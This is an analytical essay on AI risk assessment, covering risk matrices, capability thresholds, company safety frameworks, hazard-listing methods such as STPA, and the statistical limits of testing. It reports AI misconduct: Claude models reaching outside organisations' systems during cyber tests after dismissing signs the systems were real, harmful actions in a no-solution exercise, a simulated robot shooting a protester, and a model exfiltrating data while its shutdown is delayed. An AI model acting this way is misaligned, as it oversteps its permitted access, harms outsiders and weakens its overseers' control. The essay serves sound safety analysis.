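Gipiškis and colleagues include a risk matrix in their catalogue of measures for general-purpose AI. They describe each measure without saying when to use it, and they put the text in the public domain so that standards committees can copy it. Likelihood and severity each run from 1 to 5, and the score is one multiplied by the other. As an example, they suggest these end points:

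| | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood** | under 1% | over 90% |
| **Severity** | mild inconvenience to the user | one death, or over $10 million in damage |

Three invented risks show how the matrix ranks harms. The first is a 95 per cent chance that a user suffers a mild inconvenience, which scores 5 × 1 = 5. The second is a 0.9 per cent chance of an epidemic that kills a million people, which scores 1 × 5 = 5. The third is a 95 per cent chance of a single death, which scores 5 × 5 = 25. The matrix therefore ranks the epidemic level with the inconvenience and far below the single death, although expected deaths are 9,000 for the epidemic, zero for the inconvenience and about one for the single death.

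Range compression explains this, both at the top of the severity scale and at the bottom of the likelihood scale. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the limits that British nuclear regulators use for the risk of death to a member of the public. A risk above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Both figures fall in the lowest likelihood class of the matrix, so it could give the same rating to a plant with an unacceptable risk and a plant with a broadly acceptable one.

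A better matrix could avoid some of these faults. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from other industries for companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of mental tasks. They strongly recommended only three, including risk matrices. They argue that a matrix is easy to use, helps managers and auditors see which risks matter most, and lets a company compare a catastrophe with the financial and legal risks its board already considers. The last point has some force, because a company can easily neglect a danger that it never lists alongside lost revenue.

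They also recognize the method's weaknesses and propose repairs. They suggest adding a "global" class above "catastrophic" and weighting consequence more heavily, so that a global harm of middling likelihood gets top priority while a "major" harm gets second priority even at the highest likelihood. They want the likelihood scale to specify a time period. They warn that splitting a risk into more detailed parts lowers the rating of each part, as the UK Ministry of Defence found with accidents.

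Where likelihood is too uncertain, Koessler and Schuett suggest replacing it with vulnerability, which depends mainly on how good the existing controls are. Vulnerability is easier to assess than the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, because a company can test its own controls. But the result is no longer risk as Guide 51 defines it, because a model may be highly vulnerable to a form of misuse that nobody wants to attempt.

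### Capability is not risk

Most AI companies have chosen capability thresholds instead of risk matrices. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company must add safeguards, whatever the estimated probability of harm. The approach spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They could define these thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors.

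Koessler and colleagues compare thresholds based on training computing power, capabilities and risk. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, so they would use it only to pick out models for closer study. The AI Act does this with its threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Capabilities are a better guide, and companies can test for them. Society cares about risk itself, but current estimates of it are highly unreliable.

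An invented example shows how far capability and risk can diverge. Suppose ten groups a year attempt a certain attack. Each has a 1 per cent chance of success without a model's help and a 3 per cent chance with it. The model then adds

10 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.2 successful attacks a year,

or one every five years. If identity checks keep nine of the ten groups from using the model, it adds 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. The capability is the same in both cases. It would also be the same if a hundred groups were trying. A threshold based on capability alone can thus be too strict where few people have the means or the wish to do harm, and too lax where many do.

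A risk threshold would limit the added attacks directly. It would also let a company hold different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to the same limit on expected deaths. Because the company would set the limit in advance, it could not see an estimate and then decide that the risk was acceptable. The company could still choose its safeguards, which is useful while the technology is changing.

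But someone has to estimate the risk. In the example, testers might measure part of the rise from 1 to 3 per cent by having people attempt tasks with and without the model, but they can't learn from testing the model how many groups will try. Koessler and colleagues also warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Someone must also decide how much risk a model's benefits can justify, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to do this. For industrial robots, a standards committee has already made such a decision by setting performance level d as the normal requirement, but general-purpose AI has no equivalent.

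Their solution is to use the risk threshold behind the scenes. A company first decides how much added risk it would tolerate, then uses risk models to find the capability at which a model would exceed it, and makes that capability the trigger. If the company in the example would accept 0.05 added attacks a year from ten groups, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most

0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005, or half a percentage point.

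Testers then look for signs that the model gives that much help. The figure of ten groups is still a guess, but outsiders can challenge it now that it is written down. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. That seems right, though it helps little if a company skips the first step and picks a capability just because it sounds alarming.

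Common numbers would also help with the total risk from all companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) points out that discussion tends to concentrate on individual companies while society accepts the risk from all of them together. If 15 companies each accepted an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14, or 14 per cent.

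The Code requires each company to judge the overall systemic risk from its own model, and no signatory has to add in anyone else's.

### Thresholds and safety cases at three companies

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, originally tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

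One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of models above this threshold make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This test again involves probability, but it doesn't set a numerical limit.

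Another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research itself, is far more exact. One way to cross it is for progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, if models would normally improve ninefold in a year by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, doubled progress means an 81-fold improvement in the same year. Crossing the threshold can trigger safeguards, but the threshold measures the speed of development rather than the chance of any particular harm.

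A "strong argument" of this kind resembles a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. Stelling and colleagues write that safety cases for frontier AI usually argue that the model cannot do the harm, that controls would stop it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. A safety case can combine test results, security measures and expert judgement without reducing them to one score. Its quality depends on who checks it. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments. It now publishes Risk Reports that assess the overall risk from its models and whether the benefits justify it, and it aims to have independent experts review these reports.

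OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI judges how likely severe harm is with its safeguards in place. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* states that OpenAI estimates severity and probability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and is still working on an approach to manipulation. However, the published tiers describe only what a model can do. For example, the second tier for weapons is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

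Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in 2024, also relies on capability thresholds. All three companies have taken precautions because a model might have reached a biological threshold. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from an organisation that tests AI models, cites Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as examples. The template then presumes that any model with similar test scores has reached the threshold too. This is practical, but it carries the uncertainty about those three models over to every later model compared with them.

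The documents also differ greatly in how bad an outcome must be:

| Source | Severity line |
|---|---|
| **Gipiškis and colleagues** | one death or over $10 million (top class of the matrix) |
| **OpenAI** | more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, in a single incident |
| **METR** | more than 100 deaths (chemical and biological weapons) |
| **Anthropic** | consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse (novel chemical and biological weapons) |

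An attack that killed 60 people would be in the top class of the matrix. It would be above OpenAI's threshold, below METR's, and far below Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic addresses the legal definition in separate documents.

### A threshold in use

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest cyber threshold. A model reaches this threshold if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the threshold. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model for dangerous actions.

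OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. The company had stopped one form of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It did this partly because of Astra and partly because of a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold. The company released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

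The threshold led to costly action within days, without anyone first having to agree on the probability of a disaster. A risk estimate could hardly have worked as fast. But the threshold could not be used to determine whether the model was safe enough to release 27 days after the first warning. That depended on how much the new protections reduced the risk, and neither of the August announcements gives a figure for the reduction.

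The episode also showed that any system of tiers has a limit, because a model can reach the highest one. The Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has almost the same wording as the third and highest cyber tier in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The EU Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so if a model that meets the Critical threshold also reaches the third tier, OpenAI needs a fourth. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework.

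### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies in late 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's second framework. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that followed the best practice found for every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

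| Area | Median | Best practice of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | 20% | 75% |
| **Reducing risk** | 21% | 54% |
| **Identifying risk** | 16% | 47% |
| **Analysing and evaluating risk** | 17% | 39% |

The combined score is lowest for analysis and evaluation, the area closest to the method in ISO 12100. Companies can copy audit committees and risk officers from banks, but they have no one to copy a sound estimate of AI risk from. Every company scored below 25 per cent on whether it had defined the most risk it would accept, in terms of probability and severity. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified.

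The grades depend on the criteria, most of which come from a framework by Siméon Campos and others. Campos also helped to grade the companies. A developer who prefers safety cases to numerical limits could reasonably dispute the weight given to such limits. The graders acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company may do more or less than it writes down. It could also raise its score by publishing a maximum probability of catastrophe, even if it could not reliably tell whether its models stayed below that limit.

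Vague promises are still a problem because outsiders cannot tell when a company has broken them. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" attached to decisions as important as pausing development, and some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Revising a policy this often weakens the main protection that CSET saw in the EU Code, that companies must set their limits before they know what a model can do. Frequent revision is still reasonable when the technology changes this fast, and Anthropic publishes a log of its changes.

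## Attempts to list the hazards of a general-purpose model

The designer of a spindle moulder states the machine's limits, such as one operator cutting wood indoors, then checks each task against the hazard checklist in ISO 12100. A general-purpose model has no such limited set of tasks. In place of the checklist, researchers have tried catalogues of AI risks, taxonomies of what models know and can do, and diagrams of the people and programs that control a model. How well these work depends largely on whether anyone can still set limits for the model.

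### Machine learning inside a machine

In 2021 ISO published ISO/TR 22100-5, a short report on applying ISO 12100 to machines that use machine learning. In two of its examples, the learning does not affect safety. A crop sprayer uses cameras to tell weeds from crops and adjusts the herbicide from each nozzle, but the driver's cab keeps out the spray however the software sets the nozzles. A laser cutter learns better ways to lift finished parts out of a metal sheet, and guards keep people away from the cutting table while it learns.

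The third example is a driverless truck in a factory, where the learning does matter:

| | Truck without AI | Truck with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Route** | fixed in advance | variable, chosen by the software |
| **Area of movement** | fixed | variable within a set boundary |
| **Contact with people** | known in advance | unknown within the boundary |
| **Speed** | fixed | variable up to a set limit |
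| **Hazard** | collision | collision |

The AI makes a collision harder to predict, because the truck may speed up, turn suddenly or enter a narrow space. But the hazard is the same, and the designer can still fit sensors that stop the truck when someone is near, or limit its speed so that contact does no harm.

ISO concludes that ISO 12100 can "completely" address the risks AI brings to machinery, as long as the assessment follows the intended use and limits the manufacturer has specified. Its report does not apply to AI that acts beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects, or to safety systems that use AI. It would therefore not cover the truck's sensors if they used machine learning to recognise people.

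A truck can only hit what is within its boundary, whereas the damage a language model can do depends on who acts on its text or which program runs its commands.

### Khlaaf's case for an operating envelope

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security company Trail of Bits, argues that nobody can properly assess a general model without limits on its use. She calls the evaluation of such models "intractable" because they have so many applications, each with its own risks. She compares them with aircraft, where regulators certify a particular design against specific requirements and have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle that might be used anywhere.

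Khlaaf's remedy borrows an idea from self-driving cars, whose makers define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the car is meant to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. She wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model. For each use, assessors would describe the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, the legally protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake.

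Even one application leaves a lot to consider. Khlaaf's sample list has 8 roles for people, 6 parts of the system, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which gives

8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations.

With all 17 of Khlaaf's applications, there are 108,528 combinations. She doesn't ask assessors to examine every one, and they could dismiss most at a glance. But the list only prompts them to look for hazards, which they still have to find themselves.

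Her argument is strongest for organisations that use a model for a particular purpose. A hospital that wants summaries of patient notes can state who will read them and what happens next. It can then identify hazardous situations, such as a doctor prescribing penicillin because the summary left out an allergy. After that, the steps of ISO 12100 work much as they do for a machine.

The argument is weaker for deliberate misuse. Using the same model to write fraudulent letters falls outside every intended use, so every assessment could be sound and still omit the fraud. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the assessment of a system in its context of use "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety concerns what a model might do in any context, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. The developer can't leave the upstream work to its customers,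 because it has to decide whether to release the model before most of them start using it.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) restate Khlaaf's point about military AI, objecting that developers still do not specify precisely what their systems are for. They add that developers have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic institutions.

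One reply to Khlaaf is that an assessor can set limits on a deployment even if the model has none, for example by considering only its use by the developer's own engineers. This makes the analysis manageable but also makes it easy to leave out awkward hazards. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warn that people who want to argue that a system is safe may choose a "convenient bounded context" narrower than its real use. The limits also may not last. Ziosi and colleagues point out that other companies adapt frontier models and build them into their own products, and that hazards can go unnoticed where one company's work meets another's.

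Assessors can also work backwards from harms, since there are far fewer kinds of serious harm than uses of a model. On a fishbone diagram, they write the harm at the head and add possible causes as bones. According to Ziosi and colleagues, Koessler and Schuett consider this technique useful when much is uncertain, but unsuitable for causes that reinforce one another, such as competition between AI companies. The EU's Code of Practice also starts from harms when it requires companies to assess four named risks. Working backwards avoids listing every use, but it can't find the causes of a harm that nobody has thought of.

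### Catalogues and their overlaps

The MIT AI Risk Repository, compiled by Peter Slattery and colleagues, catalogues observed and predicted risks from AI. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe it as large and varied, with many overlapping entries. They take this as a sign that AI risks are much less standardised than risks in other fields. Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system might fail, but Jackson and colleagues say this is not possible for frontier AI.

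Overlapping entries in a hazard catalogue can distort the risk ratings. If a catalogue lists fraud, impersonation and manipulation separately, a scam in which a model imitates a relative's voice to get money fits all three. An assessor who rates each entry in full counts the scam three times. One who divides such scams among the entries may make the risk under each entry look minor, a problem similar to what the UK Ministry of Defence calls "accident splitting".

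A catalogue entry is also less specific than the hazardous situations in ISO 12100. "Fraud", for example, leaves unclear who is exposed, what the model contributes and what could prevent the harm. The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues also lists measures alongside the sources of risk, but a developer must still work out which entries apply to its model. Khlaaf makes the same criticism of attempts to collect every possible harm. Koessler and Schuett warn that a long list can look complete when it is not, but they still recommend risk taxonomies because these reduce blind spots and help people use the same terms.

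Overlaps between lists could be useful in one way. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for two teams that list hazards separately. If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

Together the teams have found 50 different hazards, so they have probably missed about 10. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Teams that read the same papers will tend to list the same well-known dangers. If this raised the overlap to 25, the estimated total would fall to 48 and the number missed to 3, although neither team had become better at finding hazards. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum.

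### Tracing a harm from what a model can do

Wisakanto and colleagues consider it impossible to enumerate all the ways AI could cause harm. They propose sampling the possibilities systematically, using four categories of "aspects":

- *capabilities*: what the model can do, such as plan or write
- *domain knowledge*: what it knows about, such as biology or psychology
- *affordances*: what its surroundings allow it to do, such as send emails
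- *impact domains*: where harm occurs, among individuals, in society or in the natural world

Assessors divide these categories into ever narrower groups until they reach individual hazards. One example starts with a public catalogue of hacking techniques, MITRE ATT&CK. It includes phishing, in which attackers use fake messages to get into a network. Applied to AI, this suggests a model that tailors each message to its recipient, and Wisakanto and colleagues put this hazard under knowledge of psychology. With an invented town council as the victim, the path from the model to the harm might be:

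1. The model knows what makes people trust a message (domain knowledge).
2. It can write a different message to every employee (capability).
3. A criminal has connected it to an email account (affordance).
4. A clerk believes one of the messages and changes a supplier's bank details.
5. The council loses money meant for home care, and some residents go without help (impact domain).

In *bottleneck analysis*, the assessor imagines one aspect at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same. If the model became more persuasive but had no email account, the criminal would still have to send every message by hand. If it gained access to thousands of accounts, it could target every council in the country even if its writing did not improve. This suggests that the developer should pay particular attention to email access.

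The assessor also looks for harms from incompetence. In the council phishing example, the model does a harmful task well. A model that sorts the clerk's inbox could cause the same loss by failing to recognise a fake invoice. A team that considers only criminals or only errors may miss one of these hazards.

The method still depends on the people using it, because Wisakanto and colleagues give only illustrative hazards at the lowest level and expect assessors to add their own. Two teams could therefore produce different lists for the same model. Wisakanto and colleagues also choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible for finding hazards but less helpful for estimating probabilities, since a roughly described path gives assessors little to base a number on.

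### Looking for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses people want to prevent and examines how the commands that control a system could lead to them. It uses no probabilities. Unlike ISO, it defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions. On a meat slicer, the blade is a hazard under ISO's definition, while the hazard in STPA would be something like the blade spinning while a hand is within reach.

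The analyst draws a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, the analyst then considers four ways it could be unsafe. Take the command that stops the lathe robot when someone opens the gate:

- *It is missing.* The robot keeps moving.
- *It causes harm itself.* The sudden stop makes the robot drop a heavy part.
- *It comes at the wrong time.* The worker reaches the arm before it stops.
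- *It lasts for the wrong time.* The robot restarts while the worker is still inside.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a company that uses an AI model for its own research without knowing whether it can trust the model. The paper sets the system boundary at the company and names six losses, all to the company. It lists 18 hazards and analyzes one in detail, in which the model sends confidential data to outsiders.

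One command he examined was shutting down the model, which staff might do too late. In his scenario, they notice an attempt to send out data, but managers want to finish an urgent project and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them, so the shutdown is delayed even though no component has failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same general point, that a loss can occur even when every part of a control loop works properly. The company can fix the problem by deciding in advance who may order a shutdown, and it can see that this is worthwhile without knowing how likely the scenario is.

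Mylius answers the objection that the method takes too much work by citing a trial at Google, where two engineers applied it part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the trial concerned the reliability of an online service, which has a much clearer purpose than a general-purpose model.

His trial provides only modest evidence that STPA finds more than other methods. He compared his results with a sketch of a safety case for the same scenario, and the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. He accepts that another systematic method might have found the same problems.

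Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a typical AI company whose engineers use a model to write code. They found that a shutdown could come too late if the company's procedure is slow or the warning is delayed. They also reviewed companies' published safety frameworks and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For example, the frameworks give someone the authority to extend a model's use but name nobody who can restrict it. Companies may have assigned that authority internally without publishing it.

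The Functional Resonance Analysis Method is another way to find how ordinary work gradually makes a system less safe. Staff may grant more exceptions to the rules, remove alarms that never catch anything, and review more code in the same time. Each change is reasonable, but together they can weaken every safeguard. A new model can suddenly have the same effect if the company's monitoring still suits the old one.

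Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would identify different hazards from the same sources. They decline to rate severity or likelihood, because the public record has too little data and any ratings would look more reliable than they are. STPA can therefore replace ISO's checklist for finding hazards, but it can't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The intrusions during cybersecurity tests

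These lists can be checked against incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. On 30 July, the company reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the first review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar or worse severity.

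In the tests, the models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic at first considered the cases closer to operational failures, but after a fuller investigation it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by dismissing evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly.

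Published lists covered the incidents only in general terms. The EU Code already required companies to assess cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier reports on its models, and it does not regard the incidents as a new kind of failure. But it acknowledges that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate them". It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality.

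The boundaries of both STPA trials left out these incidents. Mylius excluded work done before deployment, which is when these tests took place. One of the hazards he lists, a model opening an unauthorised channel to the outside, is close to what happened, but he considered only losses to the AI company. Carlucci and colleagues published their analysis the month before the first disclosure. Their boundary was the developer's own organisation, whereas these incidents began in a partner's test environment and affected outsiders. One of their hazards, that safeguards do not match a model's abilities, would fit these incidents but also almost any other serious incident.

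The lists named the hazard but not the situation in which it could cause harm, like a machinery assessment that lists a blade but not an assistant cleaning it while the motor is on. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) could have helped, because it has analysts look for false beliefs about the system. Someone who had applied it to the tests might have considered what a model would do if its instructions wrongly said it was offline. This is easy to see in hindsight, and there is no way to know whether an analyst would have thought of it in time.

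An entry for accidental internet access would still have been too narrow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access. The entry "The model acts on outside systems without permission" covers both cases. Assessors need broad entries like this one so that they don't miss the next variation, but they also need specific entries because broad ones don't show testers what to try.

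### Using a list that may be incomplete

Once a hazard is listed, a developer can test for it repeatedly. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs, compared with about a third for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how realistic the exercise is, but the company can compare results across models to see whether a known problem is getting better.

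A list of hazards, however long, is also more useful if it states what it leaves out. A regulator who read that an analysis excluded testing before release, or harm to outsiders, could ask who was responsible for those parts.

Developers should be careful about adding up the risks on such a list. Even if none of the risks overlap, the total leaves out the scenarios nobody has thought of, which Kaplan and Garrick put in an "other" category. A low total may therefore only mean that the assessors missed the main hazard.

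Some protections work against hazards that nobody has listed. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. It now also has monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly gets online, whatever the reason. These measures resemble the fence around a robot, which protects workers from faults the designer never thought of. Like a fence, they need checking, since in these tests people had only assumed the barrier was there. A test is also much easier to isolate than a chatbot that millions of people use, because the chatbot is only useful if its answers reach them.

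## What accident records and tests can establish about rare disasters

After describing a hazard, assessors have to estimate how probable the harm is. They can run the system and count its failures, or look at the accident record of similar systems. Both methods work well for failures that happen often, but a claim that a disaster will happen only once in a million years is much harder to check.

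### How long a test has to run

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* each time it runs. The chance that *n* runs in a row all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

After *n* runs without a failure, engineers can rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a clean record very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means less than 5 per cent, the highest value they cannot rule out is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n* this gives

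p ≈ 3/n

because e⁻³ is about 0.05. After 300 clean runs, the system could still fail once in 100 runs. The same rule works for hours of operation.

The strictest performance level for a robot's safety functions allows at most one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years. For a gate switch, engineers instead measure how quickly its parts wear out and calculate the failure rate from that. Software has no parts that wear out. A programming mistake is there from the start and causes a failure when the software receives an input that triggers it.

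In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years.

Fixing faults as engineers find them and extrapolating the improvement can still take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which six stages of repair cut one program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

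Another idea is to have two teams write the program separately, so that one version can take over if the other fails. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if just 1 per cent of one version's failures also affect the other, both will fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at such low failure rates, since that would take as long as testing the whole system.

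Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. For an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system with *T* failure-free hours will survive another *t* hours is

T / (T + t)

A robot that has worked for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 9,000. Good development methods and experience with similar software can justify somewhat more confidence, but not enough to replace thousands of years of failure-free operation. Littlewood's later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

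According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. A program may still be much more reliable than its tests can prove.

### Robots run by general-purpose models

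General-purpose models can now control robots, but published results are far from the rates that safety functions require. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models operated a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted it ten times in new rooms. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded in all ten toy piano episodes, but no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

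Google DeepMind has had better results with a physical robot on a narrower job. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduces a model for controlling robots. In a test on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid running this model and a companion model picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into the order the line needed, succeeding 96 per cent of the time. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), notes that the company did not disclose how many trials there were or how long they took. Without the number of trials, it is hard to judge how high the true failure rate could be. 24 successes in 25 trials would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 18 per cent, while 960 in 1,000 would put the limit at about 5 per cent.

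Neither figure measures how often robots fail dangerously. A robot that leaves a shirt on the chair has failed its task but hurt no one, and one that knocks over a child while delivering a box may count as a success. The simulated test closest to a safety measure is the walking task, in which the robot had to reach its goal without moving a package. Every model succeeded in all ten of its scored attempts, but so few attempts don't rule out a failure rate as high as 26 per cent.

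The same caution applies to *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), in which models controlled a simulated delivery robot that had a gun among its tools. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs. Three other models never shot anyone. The difference between the models is real, but 30 runs of one scene without a shooting cannot rule out that a model would shoot someone in about one of every eleven runs.

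The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both in text and in control of a simulated robot. In text, the models were nearly always safe. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Even a million safe text answers about knives and toddlers would therefore have put no limit on the robot's failure rate. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the 30 per cent is not an estimate of the failure rate in real homes.

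Testers also rarely have long to collect hours on a single model. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported that nine of the ten highest-ranked systems for controlling robots were less than three months old. Collecting 30 million hours in three months would take about 14,000 robots running day and night, and testers would have to start again with the next model. As with other machines that learn, a manufacturer can avoid this by setting limits that the model cannot change, such as a maximum arm speed.

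### Nuclear reactors

When testing would take too long, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a chain of events and multiplies their probabilities. Jackson and colleagues trace its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Its analysts worked backward from a disaster to find combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it, and forward from a fault, such as a burst pipe, to determine what would happen if each safety system worked or failed.

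The study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have since operated for a total of more than 20,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies about one core melt. Three major accidents have involved core melts: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

Three accidents instead of one is weak evidence that the method failed. If the true rate were one in 20,000 reactor-years, three or more accidents would still happen by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The record alone is compatible with any rate from about one accident in 2,300 reactor-years to one in 32,000, even if we generously assume that all reactors are equally safe.

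The result also depends on how meltdowns are counted. The Fukushima accident destroyed three reactor cores, and counting each one separately would raise the total to five. A broader definition of core damage would add several smaller accidents, such as two at Saint-Laurent in France. But the study examined American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with different weaknesses. The United States has had one meltdown in more than 4,000 reactor-years. The study's figure implies roughly a one-in-five chance of a meltdown in that time, so the American record is only weak evidence against it.

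Fukushima also shows how a shared cause can undo a multiplied probability, since the tsunami flooded most of the plant's backup generators at once.

### The Space Shuttle

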